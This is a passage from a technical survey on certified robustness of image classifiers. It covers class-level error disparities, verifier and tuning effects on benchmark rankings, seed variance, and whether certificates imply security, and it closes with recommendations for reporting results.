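|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Adversarial training widens the gap in error rate between cats and cars on unattacked images from 9.5 to 28.7 points. But cats have about six times the error rate of cars with or without adversarial training, so the training might just multiply all errors by about three. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility and use a simple model to show that robust training can also shift errors from one class to another.

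The model uses a linear classifier to separate two equally common Gaussian classes, one more spread out than the other. The best linear classifier gives every coordinate the same weight, so the problem reduces to choosing a boundary on a line. Suppose the narrow class is centred at −3 with a standard deviation of 1, the wide class is centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and an adversary can move any point by 1. The best boundaries with and without the adversary give these error rates.

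| Boundary | Narrow, no attack | Wide, no attack | Narrow, under attack | Wide, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.78, best without an adversary | 1.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.3% |
| −0.34, best with an adversary | 0.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

A move of 1 is a full standard deviation for the narrow class but only half of one for the wide class, so an attack at the first boundary does more damage to the narrow class. Moving the boundary away from the narrow class lowers the average error under attack but raises the wide class's error. Without an attack, the average error rises only from 2.1% to 2.6%, while the ratio between the two classes' error rates rises from about 2 to 12. Xu and colleagues prove that the boundary always shifts in this direction in their model, as long as the perturbation is too small to bring the two centres together.

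This result applies to certificates too, because a linear classifier's certified radius is exact. For deep networks it is only an analogy. Robust training makes the narrow class more accurate in this model, whereas in practice it makes every class less accurate. A second version of the model adds features that an adversary can easily reverse. Robust training must discard these features, which raises the error rate of both classes, but more for the wide class.

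Unequal class sizes have a similar effect. Suppose both classes have a standard deviation of 1 and centres at −2 and 2, but one is ten times as common. Without an adversary, the best boundary misclassifies 7.7% of the rare class and 0.5% of the common one. If an adversary can move points by 1, the best boundary shifts further towards the rare class and misclassifies 19.8% of it even when no points are moved. The boundary shifts because attacks weaken the evidence for both classes, so the class frequencies have more influence on it. CIFAR-10 has equally large classes, so unequal class sizes cannot explain its results.

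### How noise shrinks a class's region

Smoothing can harm a class even if the base classifier classifies it correctly. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) study a base classifier that assigns everything inside a ball to class A and everything outside to another class. Class A's share of the votes is highest at the centre of the ball, but it loses even there if more than half the noisy copies of the centre point land outside.

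If the ball has radius 1, this happens at σ = 0.65 in three dimensions, at σ = 0.14 in 50 dimensions, and at σ = 0.018 in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. The required σ falls because the typical length of the noise grows with the square root of the dimension.

The region shrinks before it disappears. In the earlier example of a ball around a CIFAR-10 image, smoothing with σ = 0.5 reduces the radius of class A's region from 28.54 to 6.8. The smoothed classifier therefore assigns an image 10 units from the centre to the other class, even though the image is more than 18 units inside the base classifier's boundary.

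A region that extends infinitely in one direction can also shrink. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a class occupies a narrow cone, the tip of its region moves inward by a distance proportional to σ. They also computed, in 25 dimensions, the largest certified radius that any σ can give a point on the cone's axis. This radius was at most 84% of the distance to the base classifier's boundary when the cone's sides were at 80° to its axis, and at most 49% when they were at 10°.

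Dimension has a smaller effect if the region can grow with it. With pixel values between 0 and 1, images can be up to √d/2 from the centre of the pixel range, and this distance grows as fast as the noise. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that, in any dimension, a class gets no certificates if its region lies within the ball containing the training images and σ is 0.708 or more. But Cohen and colleagues certified images at σ = 1, so training on noise must extend at least some regions far beyond this ball.

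Still, the gap between classes grows as the noise increases over the usual range. Mohapatra and colleagues trained networks on noisy CIFAR-10 images and measured the accuracy of the smoothed classifiers on unperturbed images.

| Noise σ | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.0 | 20.8% | 72.8% |

Each figure is an upper limit on that class's certified accuracy at any radius. Cats were the worst class at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.

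Networks trained without noise did much worse. At σ = 0.25, their accuracy was zero on at least three-quarters of the classes but 72% on one class. Training on noise helps because it enlarges the regions of compact classes, but Mohapatra and colleagues argue that it can enlarge some of them too much. Using 25 noisy copies of each training image instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 46% to 52%, but 50 copies reduced it to zero.

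Nobody measured the shapes of the regions, so the experiments do not establish that cats do badly because their region is compact. Noise also hides the fine details that distinguish a cat from a dog, which would widen the gap whatever the shapes. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the more spread-out class does worse, which is the opposite of what the compactness explanation predicts. Shrinkage from voting cannot explain why dogs also do worse than trucks with COAP, which uses no noise.

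### Raising the worst class

To help the worst class, Jin and colleagues use the confusion matrix, which records how often the smoothed classifier mistakes each class for each other class. Each column sums to one class's error rate. They prove a bound on the worst class's error that depends on the matrix's largest singular value, and add a training loss that gives more weight to the mistakes that increase this value most. However, the singular value can be much smaller than the worst class's error rate. If only one of ten classes has errors and they are spread evenly over the other nine, its error rate is three times the singular value.

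Ten more passes through the data with this loss raised the worst class's certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 32% to 42% in a network already trained on noise with σ = 0.25. Overall certified accuracy stayed at 60.0%. The class that had been worst therefore gained at least five certified images, and the other nine classes together lost as many, an average of about one percentage point each. In the same setting, four methods designed to make adversarial training fairer reached 32% to 36% for the worst class. The new loss helped less at larger radii. With σ = 0.5 and radius 1, the worst class went from one certified image to two.

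Another approach is to choose in advance which classes to protect. Zhang and Evans train the network to classify all images correctly but apply the certified loss only to the chosen class, or to chosen pairs of classes. When they chose dogs on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy for dogs rose from 42.8% to 71.1%, and natural accuracy over all classes rose from 68.2% to 69.3%. For trucks, certified accuracy rose from 64.4% to 84.6%. Their tables do not give the certified accuracy of the other nine classes, which probably fell sharply because the loss does not reward robustness for them. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies the same idea to smoothing and reports an improvement of about 20% for the chosen classes over the best standard training method, with about the same overall certified accuracy.

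## What does a benchmark's certified accuracy hide?

Certified accuracy depends on the network, the training settings, the verifier, the random seed and the test images. Researchers who propose a new method often change several of these at once and report a single figure, so readers can't tell which change produced a higher accuracy.

Changing only the verifier can reverse a ranking. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks in three ways at an l∞ radius of 2/255. MN-BaB is a complete verifier that uses branch and bound.

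| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.9% | 54.9% | 57.1% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% |

MTL-IBP ranks first with MN-BaB as the verifier, but seems to have failed completely with IBP. The choice between complete verifiers matters much less. MN-BaB and OVAL, another complete verifier, gave different results on only 15 of the 10,000 test images at 2/255 and on nine at 8/255.

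### Gains from code and tuning

Before *CTBENCH*, researchers usually compared a new method with figures copied from earlier papers, which had used different verifiers, time limits and training schedules. *CTBENCH* put six certified training methods into one library and tuned the settings of each. At radius 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy fell from 10.4 points in the published results to 8.4 in the new ones. On MNIST at radius 0.3, TAPS's lead over IBP fell from 0.52 points to 0.15.

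Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, which rescales neuron values using the average and spread of each training batch. They say that nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the corrections and the tuning, because the corrected code can train with settings that the old code could not. They could compare the steps in turn for one case, IBP on MNIST at 0.3. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%, the new code with the old settings gave 93.18%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. The comparison between the first two figures is still unreliable, because the published figure was the best of three runs.

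On a smaller, five-layer network (the accuracies suggest that the dataset is again MNIST at 0.3), MTL-IBP's large lead over IBP disappeared when the library changed, so the lead was misleading as evidence for MTL-IBP's loss. With an earlier library, IBP certified 81.8% of the images and MTL-IBP 91.5%. With the *CTBENCH* library, IBP certified 92.9% and MTL-IBP 92.5%.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

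Most certified training methods have settings that trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy, so a single result also reflects the balance the researchers chose. One SABR network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has 83.1% natural and 60.0% certified accuracy, while another has 79.9% and 64.5%. A Pareto front is the set of results that no other result beats on one measure without losing on the other. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare these fronts instead of single networks.

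The searches for the fronts varied nearly all the training settings of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP at the same time, including the learning rate, the optimiser, the length of each training phase, the strength of regularisation, the radius used in training and the settings specific to each method. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to choose the next settings to try. Each method got three searches of 100 trials per benchmark. Quick, incomplete verifiers scored the trials, and α,β-CROWN then certified a selection of the best networks.

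For each method, the table compares the *CTBENCH* networks with the network that has the highest certified accuracy among those Kaulen and colleagues list. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset and l∞ radius | Method | *CTBENCH* | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
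| | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.1 / 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.3 / 32.6 | 49.7 / 34.8 |
| | SABR | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 51.9 / 35.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8 / 19.8 | 31.9 / 21.8 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| | SABR | 30.6 / 21.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
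| | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

At a radius of 8/255, the four methods are within a percentage point of each other in certified accuracy, and all four contribute networks to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP, the two older methods, have the best trade-offs where natural accuracy is high. One IBP network has 62.2% natural accuracy and 28.3% certified accuracy, while the SABR network with the highest natural accuracy has 59.1% and 28.7%. SABR and MTL-IBP are better where certified accuracy matters more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled.

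The newer methods have a real advantage at small radii. Only SABR and MTL-IBP appear on the combined fronts for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and Tiny ImageNet, with SABR ahead at high natural accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. Retuning cut CROWN-IBP's deficit to MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 7.3 to 3.7 points, but IBP is still 8.6 points behind.

These fronts also weaken the evidence for distillation. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads the *CTBENCH* version of MTL-IBP by 0.7 points at 2/255 and 0.4 points at 8/255. It leads the retuned version by only 0.5 and 0.1 points. A fair comparison would give AD-CERT the same search, which might widen its lead again.

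### Which settings mattered

SABR's certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rises by almost 8 points, the largest gain in the table. Mao and colleagues set λ, the relative size of SABR's small box, to 0.4 on this dataset, and their tuning procedure either kept the published value or raised it. The search by Kaulen and colleagues selected a value of about 0.002, along with a larger training radius and a wider attack. In *CTBENCH*, MTL-IBP appears to be 6.8 points better than SABR, but after the search the gap is 1.8 points. Neither gap isolates the effect of the loss function, because that effect depends on the other settings.

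Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in accuracy between trials each setting accounts for. The main trade-off setting was important for both newer methods (λ for SABR, and α, the weight on the IBP loss, for MTL-IBP). The training and attack radii also mattered on many benchmarks. On Tiny ImageNet, the search selected α = 0.001, while the smallest value Mao and colleagues tried was 0.01.

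IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when training continued to give some weight to the loss on unperturbed images. Recent work had left this out of the original training procedure, so it compared newer methods with weakened versions of the older ones.

For CROWN-IBP, the best mixture of tight and loose bounds depended on the radius. At 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy was trained with CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds throughout. At 8/255, training for the best network had switched entirely to the looser IBP bounds by the time the training radius stopped growing. This fits the earlier evidence that tight relaxations help at small radii and hurt at large ones. The *CTBENCH* version used the tighter bounds at both radii.

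Kaulen and colleagues also checked whether their code was responsible for the gains. They trained networks with the settings from the original papers and got similar results, such as 53.2% for IBP at 2/255, compared with the published 52.9%. Better settings therefore seem to explain most of the gains.

### Tuning on the test set

The figures in the table are optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice and tuned the settings on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, the fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images.

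Some of this gap may also come from a smaller training set, if the final networks trained on only the remaining 40,000 images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* found a gain of about 5 points per doubling of the training set. At that rate, losing a fifth of the images would account for about 1.6 points. Retraining the chosen networks on all 50,000 images would separate the two effects.

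Selecting the best of many trials inflates results even without systematic error. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and the random seed makes their results vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 0.6 points above their true level. Kaulen and colleagues saw signs of this when they retrained their selected networks with three seeds each. Some settings now beat others on both measures, so the averages no longer formed a front.

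### How much the random seed matters

The seed determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. They stopped each run once test accuracy reached 99.4%, then used α,β-CROWN to try to certify the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with networks that detected frost in images of the surface of Mars, stopping training at 84% test accuracy.

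| Dataset | l∞ radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The natural accuracy of the MNIST networks varied by only 0.057 points. A standard deviation of 28.9 points is what we would expect if each network's certified share were a random number between 0 and 100. Le and Cao compare these figures with the largest improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. Those improvements range from about 2 to 10 points and come without confidence intervals. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing.

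The MNIST result is weak evidence about those papers, most of which use training designed to produce certificates. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way and tested them at radii where the average share certified falls steeply, by almost 60 points between 0.006 and 0.008, or nearly 30 points per 0.001. Differences of about 0.001 in the radius each network can withstand would therefore be enough to produce the observed spread between seeds. At the usual MNIST radii of 0.1 and 0.3, verifiers certify almost nothing on such networks, so the spread would be close to zero.

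The set-up may also add variation. Training stopped at a fixed accuracy, so some networks probably trained for longer than others. And since Le and Cao count timeouts as failures, part of the spread may come from how hard each network is to verify instead of how robust it is.

Their statistical test shows that the spread among their MNIST networks is significantly larger than 9.85 points, the largest improvement in the 11 papers. But it cannot show that networks trained with SABR, for example, vary by that much.

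### Seed variation in certified training

When measured directly for certified training, the variation between seeds is far smaller. Mao and colleagues trained each of their six methods with three seeds on every benchmark, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy never exceeded 0.68 points. On CIFAR-10, they found these averages and standard deviations.

| Method | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
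|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.3 ± 0.7% | 35.0 ± 0.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 56.7 ± 0.6% | 32.5 ± 0.2% |
| SABR | 63.6 ± 0.2% | 35.0 ± 0.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.0 ± 0.4% | 35.2 ± 0.2% |

Kaulen and colleagues found a maximum standard deviation of about 0.5 points and treat smaller differences as insignificant. Their three seeds give only a rough estimate, but the true value would have to be more than ten times as large to match that of Le and Cao's MNIST networks.

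Seed variation this small cannot explain MTL-IBP's 8-point lead over IBP at 2/255. It could easily explain the differences among IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255, or between SABR and MTL-IBP at 2/255. Le and Cao's warning therefore applies to many recent half-point improvements, though not to the large ones.

Some kinds of certified training vary more between seeds. For example, Jovanović and colleagues found a 9-point spread for IBP on a small MNIST network. The seed in their main comparison did best, which they attribute to having tuned the settings on it. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs for the tighter relaxations.

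In randomised smoothing, the variation depends strongly on the noise level. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) reports that the standard deviation of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.40 points at σ = 0.25 and 1.86 points at σ = 0.5. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* gives the average certified radius over five seeds at σ = 0.5 as 0.701 ± 0.015 for SmoothAdv and 0.717 ± 0.003 for consistency training, so a single run of each could easily reverse their order.

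### Whether a lucky network stays lucky

A user who deploys one network might not mind that other seeds do worse, as long as that network's advantage carries over to new images. Le and Cao tested this by splitting their 100 images into two halves and correlating the ten networks' results on one half with those on the other. The correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99 on MNIST, but between 0.31 and 0.83 on the Mars images. They conclude that picking the best seed may not give a better network on unseen data.

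The weak correlation on Mars images is about what to expect from such small samples. With 50 images, chance can shift a network's certified share by 6 or 7 points, and most of the Mars networks differed from each other by less than that, whereas the MNIST networks differed so much that chance hardly affected their ranking. A standard formula for longer tests predicts that a correlation of 0.31 between halves of 50 images would rise to about 0.98 between halves of 5,000. Ten networks are also too few to measure a correlation well, and the 95% confidence interval for the lowest value, 0.31, runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

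Networks from certified training tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues found that, of the CIFAR-10 test images, all six of their methods certified 4,311 at 2/255 and none certified 2,350. If failures were independent, the expected counts would be 507 certified by all six and 35 by none. At 8/255, all six methods failed on 5,206 images. Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty. However, all six methods train with interval bounds, so the shared failures could also come from a weakness of those bounds. Certified accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Adding very different methods, such as SortNet, to the count would help.

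### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Even a carefully measured certified accuracy may overstate how secure a network is in use. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Wrong predictions can have certificates too, so an attacker who pushes an image far enough into the wrong class creates an adversarial example that is itself certified. Researchers can check predictions against test-set labels, but a deployed system receives unlabeled images and cannot tell from a certificate whether someone has tampered with them.

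Cullen and colleagues add practical objections. An attacker can use a different norm from the certificate's, or rotate the image, which a norm-based certificate is unlikely to cover. Anyone who can see the certified radii learns where not to look for adversarial examples, which makes an attack more efficient. Users who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other defences. Cullen and colleagues argue that false confidence can cancel the benefit of partial protection.

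A stronger reply follows from the definition of a certificate. Suppose the system receives an image with a certified radius of 0.5, and the attacker can change images by at most 0.5 in the same norm. The original image lies within 0.5 of the received one, so the classifier gives both the same prediction. If that prediction is wrong, it was wrong before the attack. To turn a correct prediction into a false one with a certified radius of 0.5, the attacker has to move the image by more than 0.5. If the original was 0.3 from the decision boundary, the move must be at least 0.8.

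The system therefore doesn't need to know whether an image has been altered, as long as the limit on the attacker is realistic. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant under such a limit. Their argument is strongest when nothing enforces the limit, since an attacker who can replace the whole image has no reason to keep the changes within 2/255.

Mao and colleagues tested MNIST networks on 15 image corruptions that none had seen in training. Certified training often helped, but it failed against changes in brightness, which can alter every pixel by far more than the certified radius. A method's rank in certified accuracy was also a poor guide to its rank on corrupted images.

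### What a report should contain

To show why a method succeeds, researchers need to change one factor at a time and retune the other settings after each change. A paper that introduces both a new loss and a new architecture needs four fronts, one for each combination of old and new. This is expensive. The search for MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet alone took 1,577 hours, although half the trials were usually enough for a good approximation. The following information would let readers separate most of the causes:

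- Natural, adversarial and certified accuracy on the same images at several radii, with the number of timeouts. This separates misclassification and successful attacks from failures of proof.
- Certified accuracy under both a cheap verifier and a complete one, with the time limit. A large difference means that the result depends on expensive verification.
- The range of settings searched and the number of trials, which should be equal for the new method and its competitors.
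- Settings chosen on separate validation images, followed by retraining on the full training set and a single evaluation on the test set.
- The average and standard deviation over several seeds, not the best run. If the standard deviation is 0.4 points, five runs of each method give the difference between them a standard error of 0.25 points.
- The outcome for every test image. If one network certifies 300 images that another misses, and the reverse happens for 250, the difference on a test set of 10,000 is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.23. Treating the two results as independent samples would give a standard error of almost 0.7. Results for each image also reveal differences between classes and the images on which every method fails.
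- The memory and time needed for each certificate, how much of the work can run in parallel, and how the certified radius compares with the distances between images in the dataset. Cullen and colleagues ask for this kind of information because users cannot otherwise judge whether a method suits them or what a radius of 2, for example, means for their data.
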